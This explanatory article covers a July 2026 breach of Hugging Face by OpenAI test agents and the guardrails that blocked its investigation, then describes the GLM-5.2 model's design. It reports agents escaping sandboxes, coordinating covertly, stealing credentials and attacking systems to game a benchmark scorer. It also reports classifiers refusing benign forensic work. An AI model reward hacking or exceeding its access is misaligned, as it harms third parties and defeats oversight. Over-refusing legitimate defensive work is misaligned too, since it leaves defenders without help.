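# GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

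## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs the largest public website for sharing AI models and datasets. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, found out that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to study the attack after American models refused much of the work. GLM-5.2 is made by Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI.

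Most people use AI models through a provider's servers. A model available only this way is called a hosted model, and its provider can monitor and refuse requests. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own machines. Guardrails are the trained refusals and separate filters that providers use to stop a model from answering requests judged dangerous. An agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person directing each one. For instance, an agent looking for a flaw in a program might spend hours running the program, reading the output and trying something else.

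In security work, containment means cutting off an intruder's access and stopping further damage. Forensic analysis means using logs and other traces to reconstruct what the intruder did, accessed and took.

### The break-in, 9 to 13 July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to find a weakness in software and exploit it. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access.

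The latest official account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. According to the report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July, and parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure (the live systems that serve its users) were compromised from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face dates the start of the attack differently. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers activity from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The two datings are consistent because the agents first set up a base on a computer outside Hugging Face, in a workspace that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed, and Hugging Face counted what they did there as part of the attack.

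Hugging Face recovered the logs from that outside base while fighting off the intrusion, and used them to reconstruct the intruder's actions. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's animated replay of the log, puts the total at 17,613, with the peak on the third day, 11 July, the day OpenAI gives for the entry into production. The true number is probably higher, since Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover.

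Most of these actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

### How OpenAI's part came out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the breach public on 16 July. By then the company had closed the route in, removed the intruder from the affected systems, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials (the keys and passwords that let a person or program log in) and contacted law enforcement. It could not identify the attacker, but described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It guessed that the agent used either a hosted model whose guardrails had been bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. Axios' *Hugging Face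 says AI agent behind internal breach* gave a similar account, calling the breach one of the first documented cyberattacks led by an AI agent and reporting that nobody had yet been named as responsible.

Both guesses turned out to be wrong. The models belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI itself had loosened their restrictions.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network, where agents were still at work. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and began shutting the test down, but did not connect the activity to the breach at Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials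 in its own clean-up and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility the next day, 21 July. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems and had already started containment and forensic work when the two teams made contact. It also wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which seems overstated given the August report. The alert of 19 July concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's network, and it came three days after Hugging Face had gone public and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

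There had been earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to several, and OpenAI set them out in its report:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and getting onto the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
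- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its security tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but no such monitoring covered these tests.

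Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. OpenAI describes its models' actions as unintended.

More details emerged after the admission. Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July. On 28 July OpenAI updated its statement to disclose that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face amended its timeline to make clear that Modal, whose customer's workspace had served as the base, was not itself compromised. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary from August, defended such revisions, arguing that a dated correction preserves what each company knew and when. The fullest accounts, both released on 26 August, were OpenAI's 37-page report and a 91-page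 analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the risks of AI systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered both.

### What the agents reached

On 16 July Hugging Face reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials used by its services. The intrusion went deeper than that suggests, according to the August figures. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, private network and staff messaging system. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

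Customers were affected much less. Hugging Face reported in its July timeline that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files all pointed to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related security benchmark. The only customer records the agents read were operational data tied to search queries.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site), and it verified that its published software packages were clean. Clean packages mattered because many developers download from Hugging Face, and a poisoned one could have spread the attack to them. OpenAI's later report is consistent with the packages being clean. Agents modified one private code repository on 13 July, but the change was never included in a release.

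OpenAI reported that one agent had downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account, and that another had copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a security course, reports that Hugging Face said the intruders took no user data, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report. The same page says the repair covered roughly a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

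Nearly everything known about the extent of the breach comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings, and Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists. METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to study only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, so their report does not verify these numbers.

### From one agent to hundreds

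Hugging Face's July timeline referred to a single attacker, "the agent". This was a natural reading because most of its evidence came from one outside computer. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI disclosed for the first time that many agents had collaborated, and the independent investigation then quantified this.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarised what METR and Redwood found in about 1,300 agent transcripts. Between 7 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had neither provided nor approved. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small part of the agents OpenAI was running, which numbered in the tens of thousands according to Axios' *The 5 craziest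 discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

The board began on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately left a message in an internal service that other agents could read. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted. The first agent later passed its work to a second agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, and the second agent then directed much of the cheating.

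The agents that attacked Hugging Face used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and as trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. METR and Redwood estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents using GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on one Hugging Face worker and copied out some private data. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but the agents in the test ran it with reduced safeguards.

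OpenAI's description of the unnamed model also changed. On 21 July it called the model "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested a planned release. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had meanwhile told Fortune that the company had mentioned two models out of "a combination of different models", which left open the possibility that others were involved. OpenAI's August report names only these two for the Hugging Face intrusion, though a different internal model took part in the activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

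### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass the test. Hugging Face concluded in July that the agents had inferred it might host ExploitGym's solutions and had broken in to steal them, and OpenAI gave the same explanation. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model gets its score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

The difficulty of the test was a major factor in the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the agents to keep going, so an agent that had tried every legitimate approach had no good way to stop.

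However, METR and Redwood found in the agents' written reasoning that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, in order to trick it or tamper with it. Looking for solutions to particular tasks was among the other reasons. To complete an ExploitGym task, an agent has to produce a hidden piece of text known as a flag. Within four hours, the agents on the message board had a general method for getting flags without doing the work, so many already had their answers by the time they attacked Hugging Face. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a further check on whether the agent found the flag by exploiting the intended weakness, and they expected to fail that check.

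The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published in August, suggests that at least some of them had an idea they were doing something wrong. Forlini had suggested a month earlier that they may not even have considered it cheating. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", but weighed those doubts against the goal of finding a solution. Others looked at the message board, called what they saw unethical and declined to take part. METR and Redwood, who had many more transcripts to work from, found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried to fool the scorer.

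The agents were trying hard to get past a further check that did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The scorer tested only for the correct flag, which most of the agents already had, and the days they spent on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

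## Why did American models refuse to help with the investigation?

To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first used leading American models through commercial APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a provider's model. The requests had to include large volumes of real attack commands, payloads (the code or commands an attacker delivers to a target system) and traces of the traffic the intruder had used to control the machines it had taken over.

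The providers' guardrails blocked these requests. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face complained that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

When Hugging Face investigated the breach, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable "refused a large part of that work" because their guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and reverse-engineering it means taking it apart to see how it works. Hugging Face gave this explanation in its technical timeline on 27 July, which is quoted in *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, an account of the breach by the security company PromptArmor. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the same names and the same reason. Hugging Face's disclosure eleven days earlier had named no provider, but The Stack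 had put the refusals next to a recent statement by Anthropic, an American company, that it deliberately blocked some requests it knew were probably harmless.

The July 27 account is also milder than the July 16 one, in which Hugging Face wrote that using the hosted models "did not work". That sounds like a total failure, whereas "a large part" in the later account implies that Claude did some of the work. Neither passage gives the number of refusals.

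Some coverage claimed more than Hugging Face did. Platformer wrote that the company had been unable to use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the timeline passage names only Anthropic's. PromptArmor identified the Opus model as Opus 5, but the sentence it quoted gives no version number.

### How the guardrails work

A provider can stop a request at several points. It can train the model to decline dangerous requests. It can also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and can block a request the model would have answered. The provider can then return nothing useful or pass the blocked request to a less capable model. Staff can also review past use for patterns of abuse and act against the accounts involved.

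Anthropic used all of these on Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. The guardrails are the difference between the public product and the restricted one, so Anthropic had a strong reason to make them strict.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely to be benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The company calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected the blocks on harmless requests to frustrate users.

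The filters became stricter still just before the breach. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do, but it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. About two weeks later, Hugging Face asked Claude for help.

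Platformer writes that the Trump administration forced companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the administration at first asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company gave assurances about its guardrails. Government pressure only partly explains Anthropic's restrictions. It accounts for the extra classifier, but the large safety margin was already in place at the launch, three days before the export controls.

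The response a customer gets after a block depends on how they access the model. A Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported that Fable 5 routes cybersecurity queries to an older model, while GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block cyber work. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, happens automatically and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from later in the year, explains that API customers have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, their software receives a response marked as successful that contains a reason for stopping instead of an answer. Hugging Face was using APIs, so its tools may well have received such responses. Opus also has its own guardrails and can block a rerouted request a second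 time.

According to the same help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, and not just the user's latest message. This matters for forensic analysis because an investigator might make a harmless request, such as "put these events in order", and attach a log full of working attack code.

Anthropic did not intend to block this kind of work. In early July, Anthropic published a list that sorted cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

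- **Prohibited uses** include writing malware, running the servers that control hacked machines and moving stolen data out of a network. The classifiers are meant to block all of them.
- **High-risk dual use** covers work such as writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems. Anthropic blocks this until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".
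- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Many of these requests get through, but the safety margin catches a large fraction.
- **Benign uses** include log analysis, incident response and the reverse-engineering of malware. Anthropic says that any blocks here are likely to be false positives.

Almost everything Hugging Face says it asked for belongs in the last category, so most of the refusals were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own published standard. These mistakes were predictable, because the evidence in a break-in is largely material from the prohibited category.

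Other security workers had the same problem. CSO reported in June that Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had seen Fable 5 switch to Opus 4.8 for routine incident response and basic forensic tasks. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that everyday terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued vulnerability, frequently triggered the switch. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

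Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is compatible with what these people saw, because the figure is an average across all users. If 2% of sessions were security work and every one of them fell back, the overall rate would still be well under 5%.

### Why the text does not show who is asking

Better classifiers would have helped Hugging Face, but text alone limits what any classifier can do. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

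Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same payload and ask what the code does and which servers it contacts. 990 of them are defenders who found the payload on their own machines, and the other 10 are attackers who got hold of somebody else's tool and want to reuse it. A classifier reads each request and gives it a danger score between 0 and 1. Since the requests are identical, they all get the same score, so no threshold can block the attackers without also blocking the defenders. If the score is 0.7, a provider that blocks everything above 0.6 turns away all 1,000 people, while one that blocks only above 0.8 helps all of them.

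The same point can be put in terms of probability. Write A for "the sender is an attacker" and T for the text. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | T) = P(T | A) × P(A) / P(T).

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send this text, P(T | A) equals P(T), and the two cancel, leaving P(A). The chance that a given sender is an attacker therefore stays at 1% after the classifier processes the request.

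With 99 defenders for each attacker, blocking everyone makes sense for the provider only if helping one attacker does more than 99 times as much harm as helping one defender does good. That is hard to believe when the request is to decode a payload an intruder has already used, but it could easily be true when the request is to write a new exploit against software that runs in every hospital.

Someone who wants to know what a payload did will usually phrase the request differently from someone who wants it to evade antivirus software, and Anthropic's four categories rely on such differences. Hugging Face complained that the guardrails had missed this distinction between studying an exploit and launching one. So part of the problem was crude filtering, which Anthropic can improve.

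The harder cases are when a defender needs the same thing as an attacker. For example, a team that has just fixed a vulnerability may want a working exploit to test the fix. The payload doesn't show who is asking for it or whether they are authorised, and explaining the purpose to the model adds little because an attacker can type the same explanation. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its high-risk category, where it says legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation.

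### The case for the restrictions

Reuters reported that attackers in recent breaches involving AI had tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work, and that this had made AI companies wary of loosening their safeguards. If a provider helped everyone who claimed to be responding to an incident, attackers could get past its guardrails by making the same claim.

Anthropic also argues for blocking requests that are probably harmless. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model immune to them. Most jailbreaks only get a little way past the filter. If the filter has a wide safety margin, the requests it only just blocks are mostly harmless, so a small jailbreak gains an attacker very little. Anthropic thinks the Amazon technique was an example of this. The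 margin also blocks people with harmless requests, who in July included Hugging Face.

The breach is also evidence in favor of guardrails. OpenAI's August report concluded that the guardrails on its public products, which it had left off for the test, would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI was judging its own product, and detecting an attack does not necessarily stop it. But the models that carried out the attack had loosened restrictions, so the breach is not a good reason to think restrictions are useless.

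Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical. He told Fortune that a company under attack cannot be left with tools that refuse "to examine malicious payloads" or a provider that flags its account, and on X he called for all defenders to have more powerful models "without restrictions". Delangue has a commercial interest because his company is built around open models, but his worry about flagged accounts is a practical one, since a company could lose access to its ordinary AI tools during an attack, when it most needs them.

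### Trusted access programmes

A provider that cannot tell from the text who is asking can check the person instead. Under a trusted access programme, models refuse vetted security workers less often than ordinary users. OpenAI had such a programme well before the breach. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI was then planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

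The programme covered much of what Hugging Face would need in July. OpenAI listed malware analysis among the uses of GPT-5.5 with trusted access. Some uses stayed off limits even to approved users, and Enterprise AI World gave credential theft, stealth and malware deployment as examples.

OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only after the breach. It announced this on 21 July, when it admitted responsibility, and encouraged other defenders to apply. Membership reduced the refusals Hugging Face got from OpenAI's models but did not affect Claude's.

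By late November OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers. OpenAI describes them as follows:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and fixing vulnerabilities | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
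| Fewer refusals on | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

A company in Hugging Face's position would start with Blue, whose stated purposes include incident response. But Blue does not reduce refusals from the newest models, so a team that wants fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra needs Red.

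Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. Daybreak is not available in every region. A company's administrator must submit its application, and OpenAI may ask about the company's security capabilities and the work it wants to do. OpenAI gives no turnaround time. It says that approval is not automatic and that a commercial contract does not guarantee it.

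Even after approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and for API projects the change may not apply for about 15 minutes. OpenAI warns in its troubleshooting guide that a system may still block or reroute approved users' requests, and that the model may still decline to help. Users who think a block is wrong can contact support. OpenAI also apologises in the guide to some individual Blue users, who had to apply again after it found a fault in its own verification process and removed their access.

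Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, was narrower. PromptArmor pointed out that it covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, so it could have helped with only one of the two models that Hugging Face named. PromptArmor also noted that customers could not use Fable 5 under a zero-data-retention agreement and had to accept logging and human review. The records of a break-in often contain passwords and customer information, and many companies would not share them on those terms even if the model answered every question.

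### Controlled access and its limits in an emergency

After the breach, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that the guardrails on American models were creating an opening for competitors, but that the answer was "not simply to remove them". He said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should instead replace uniform refusal with "controlled capability allocation", which would give customers different capabilities depending on who they are.

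This proposal is the right kind of answer to the problem of identical requests because it brings in information that the text lacks. OpenAI was already doing roughly the same thing, so the proposal is best read as a call to do more of it, at every large provider.

It works badly for anyone who has not signed up in advance. An attack like the one on Hugging Face spreads within hours, so a company that discovers one on a Saturday night cannot wait for a review of unstated length. The companies least likely to have applied beforehand are presumably small ones with no security team. Providers could offer a fast emergency route, but attackers would then have a reason to fake emergencies.

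Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts. An intruder who has taken a company's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, might be able to use them to reach a model with fewer refusals. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this, since it requires organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through its API to send requests from approved network addresses, in addition to the physical keys it requires for individuals.

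For these reasons Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, so that they would not have to depend on the providers.

### What had changed by December 2026

In July, Reuters asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their safeguards were hindering security work. OpenAI pointed to its statement of 21 July, and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Anthropic's later help pages cover wrongly blocked requests in general terms but do not mention Hugging Face.

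In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier that blocks biology requests to Fable 5. But it still tells users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity, even though the models can assist with routine tasks. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology filters block before the model has answered, because false positives are rarest in biology and two other fields. Cybersecurity is not one of them, and Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. This suggests that its cybersecurity filters still made more mistakes than its filters in those fields.

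Anthropic made more changes for Opus. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists fairly specific triggers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including exploit generation and penetration testing, and says users can still scan source code for vulnerabilities. Organisations that already used Opus 4.8 through the Cyber Verification Program could use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions and without Anthropic retaining their data. The newer Opus 5.5 was not in the programme. Anthropic also says it considers "account trust signals" when refining its safeguards. It does not say what these signals are, but using them is a step away from judging requests by their text alone.

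On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Defenders would benefit if the improved filters also refused fewer legitimate requests, but the pause does not commit Anthropic to that, and a filter can stop more misuse just by blocking more requests.

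## What is GLM-5.2, and how does it work?

GLM-5.2 is a large language model that Z.ai built mainly for long programming jobs, in which an agent may work for hours and take thousands of steps. Z.ai put the trained parameters on Hugging Face on 16 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents began their attack. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already try the model by then, according to the company's documentation page, *GLM-5.2*.

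Z.ai released the parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai also promises "no regional limits" on its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*. Hugging Face therefore didn't need Z.ai's permission or a Z.ai account to use the model.

The model reads and writes only text, so it cannot read screenshots, but that matters little for logs. Its context window holds 1,048,576 tokens, about five times the roughly 200,000 of its predecessor, GLM-5.1. It can write up to about 128,000 tokens in one answer. The context window can still be too small for forensic analysis. All 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered would fit at once only if the average record were shorter than 60 tokens, and many attack commands are longer than that.

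Users can choose how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, describes two levels, high and max, and a setting that turns the reasoning off. Max is the default.

### Layers and experts

GLM-5.2 represents each token as a list of 6,144 numbers and passes the list through 78 layers that each change the numbers. It then uses the final list to calculate how likely each of the 154,880 tokens in its vocabulary is to come next. These sizes come from the model's configuration file, which SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* summarises.

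Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the token on its own. In the first three layers the feed-forward part is a single network that every token uses. The other 75 layers have a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. When a token reaches one of these layers:

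1. A small router scores the layer's 256 experts for this token.
2. The layer runs the token through the eight experts that the router picks.
3. It also runs the token through one shared expert, which every token uses.
4. It adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

Each layer has its own router and experts, so routing happens 75 times for every token. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the sub-networks a subject. The router and experts develop together in training, and it is often hard to describe what a given expert does.

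This design explains why such a large model uses only about 40 billion parameters for any one token. Each expert has about 37.7 million parameters. Nine experts in each of 75 layers come to 25.5 billion, attention adds about 13 billion, and the remaining parts bring the total to roughly 40 billion. This reduces computation, but a machine running the model still has to store every expert because the next token may use any of them.

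### Why sources give both 744 and 753 billion parameters

Z.ai's repository lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, while SemiAnalysis gives the exact number in the released files as 753,329,940,480. NVIDIA, which packages the model for its own chips, lists 744 billion on its download page (NVIDIA, *GLM-5.2*) and 753 billion on the page for its trial service (NVIDIA, 2026).

The difference is almost certainly one extra layer. The 78 main layers and the vocabulary tables have about 743.4 billion parameters, calculated from the configuration file. The files also contain a further layer that helps the model write faster. The notes to *GLM-5.2 Hybrid*, a version compressed by a user, confirm that this layer has its own full set of experts. That gives it about 9.95 billion parameters, bringing the total to 753.3 billion.

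The extra layer drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. This technique, called speculative decoding, saves time because checking several tokens together takes little longer than producing one. Z.ai reports that changes to the drafting layer and its training raised the average accepted length from 4.56 tokens to 5.47, a gain of 20%.

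The model that determines the output text has 744 billion parameters, and the download contains 753 billion.

### How sparse attention works

With ordinary attention, the model reads every earlier token in every layer for each new token. At GLM-5.2's full context, this would mean about 82 million reads per new token (78 layers times 1,048,576 positions). The work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the total grows with the square of the length, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

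GLM-5.2 avoids most of these reads with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Z.ai adopted for GLM-5. The method adds a small indexer that goes through all the earlier tokens and picks the 2,048 that look most relevant, so the main attention reads only those.

The indexer's score for an earlier token s, from the point of view of the current token t, is

score(t, s) = Σ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ).

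Here kₛ is a list of 128 numbers that describes the earlier token. Each qⱼ is a list of the same length that describes something that would make an earlier token relevant to the current one, and GLM-5.2 has 32 of them. The product qⱼ · kₛ is large when the two lists match, and max(0, …) turns negative products into zero. The weight wⱼ sets how much each of the 32 comparisons counts.

For example, suppose an intruder steals a password near the start of a log and uses it to log in 600,000 tokens later. To explain the login, the model has to connect it with the theft. When the model reaches the login, the indexer should give the tokens that record the theft a high score. If it ranks them below the top 2,048, the main attention in that layer cannot use them, though other layers may still do so.

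The indexer therefore has to learn which tokens the main attention would have weighted most heavily. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train it. They first freeze the rest of the model and train the indexer to imitate full attention. They then restrict attention to the 2,048 tokens the indexer selects and train the whole model that way.

### IndexShare

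Sparse attention greatly reduces the computation in the main attention, which reads 2,048 positions in each of 78 layers, or about 160,000 per new token. But the indexers still have to go through the whole text. If every layer ran an indexer, they would make about 82 million comparisons per new token at full context, 512 times the number of positions the main attention reads. Each comparison takes much less computation than a read, but at this length the indexers account for most of the work.

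Much of that work is repetition. Bai and colleagues at Z.ai and Tsinghua University found that neighbouring layers chose 70% to 100% of the same tokens. IndexShare, the main new feature in GLM-5.2's design, reduces this repetition by having one layer run an indexer and the next three reuse its list of positions.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka stresses that the layers share only the list. Each layer still separately calculates how much weight to give each of the 2,048 tokens and what information to take from them.

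The released model departs slightly from the one-in-four pattern. *GLM 5.2 Alis MLX Dynamic 4.5bpw*, a compressed version for Apple computers, lists indexers in layers 0, 1 and 2, and then in every fourth layer from 6 to 74, counting from zero. That makes 21 layers with an indexer and 57 without.

| At full context, per new token | Layers with an indexer | Indexer comparisons | Positions the main attention reads |
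|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 78 | 81.8 million | 160,000 |
| One layer in four | 20 | 21.0 million | 160,000 |
| GLM-5.2 as released | 21 | 22.0 million | 160,000 |

The exceptions cost little. IndexShare removes 73% of the comparisons where a strict pattern would have removed about 74%.

A likely reason for them is that early layers work poorly without their own indexers. Bai and colleagues found this when they tried to remove indexers from a finished model with 30 billion parameters. Keeping only every fourth indexer made the model noticeably worse. They got better results by removing indexers one at a time, each time testing all the remaining ones and dropping the one whose removal hurt the model's predictions least. The first 20 or so removals did almost no harm, but those after the 35th clearly made the model worse. This method matched the original model's performance with a quarter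 of the indexers.

Sharing is easier if the model trains with it. Bai and colleagues trained each remaining indexer to serve its own layer and the m layers after it, using the loss

L = Σⱼ (1 / (m + 1)) × D(pⱼ ‖ q), for j from 0 to m.

In this formula, pⱼ is the share of attention that layer j gives to each earlier token, q is the indexer's scores converted to shares, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from pⱼ. They proved that training on this sum moves the indexer in exactly the same direction as training on the average of the layers' attention. So if one of two layers gives 60% of its attention to token X and 40% to token Y, and the other gives 20% and 80%, the indexer is trained toward 40% and 60%. With this training, even the simple one-in-four pattern worked about as well as an indexer in every layer.

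Z.ai introduced IndexShare partway through GLM-5.2's training, on texts of 128,000 tokens, so that the remaining indexers could adapt to the layers that depend on them.

Sharing one list can still leave out a token that a layer needs, because the indexer before it may not have chosen that token. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which a group of layers shares the data the indexers search, but each layer makes its own selection. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, the selected tokens captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the model's attention than those selected with IndexCache, the method of Bai and colleagues. Neither model had been trained with sharing, so the loss in GLM-5.2 may well be smaller.

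### Why a 2.9-fold cut in computation is not a 2.9-fold speed-up

Z.ai reports that IndexShare cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens. A rough count from the configuration file gives a similar result, based on 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications per indexer comparison and about one per active parameter.

| Billions of multiplications per new token at full context | Indexer in all 78 layers | Indexer in 21 layers |
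|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 40 | 40 |
| Indexer comparisons | 335 | 90 |
| Main attention | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 386 | 141 |

The total falls by a factor of about 2.7, rather than four, because IndexShare does not reduce the other work. With exactly a quarter of the comparisons, it would fall by a factor of 2.9, so Z.ai may have left out the exceptions in the early layers.

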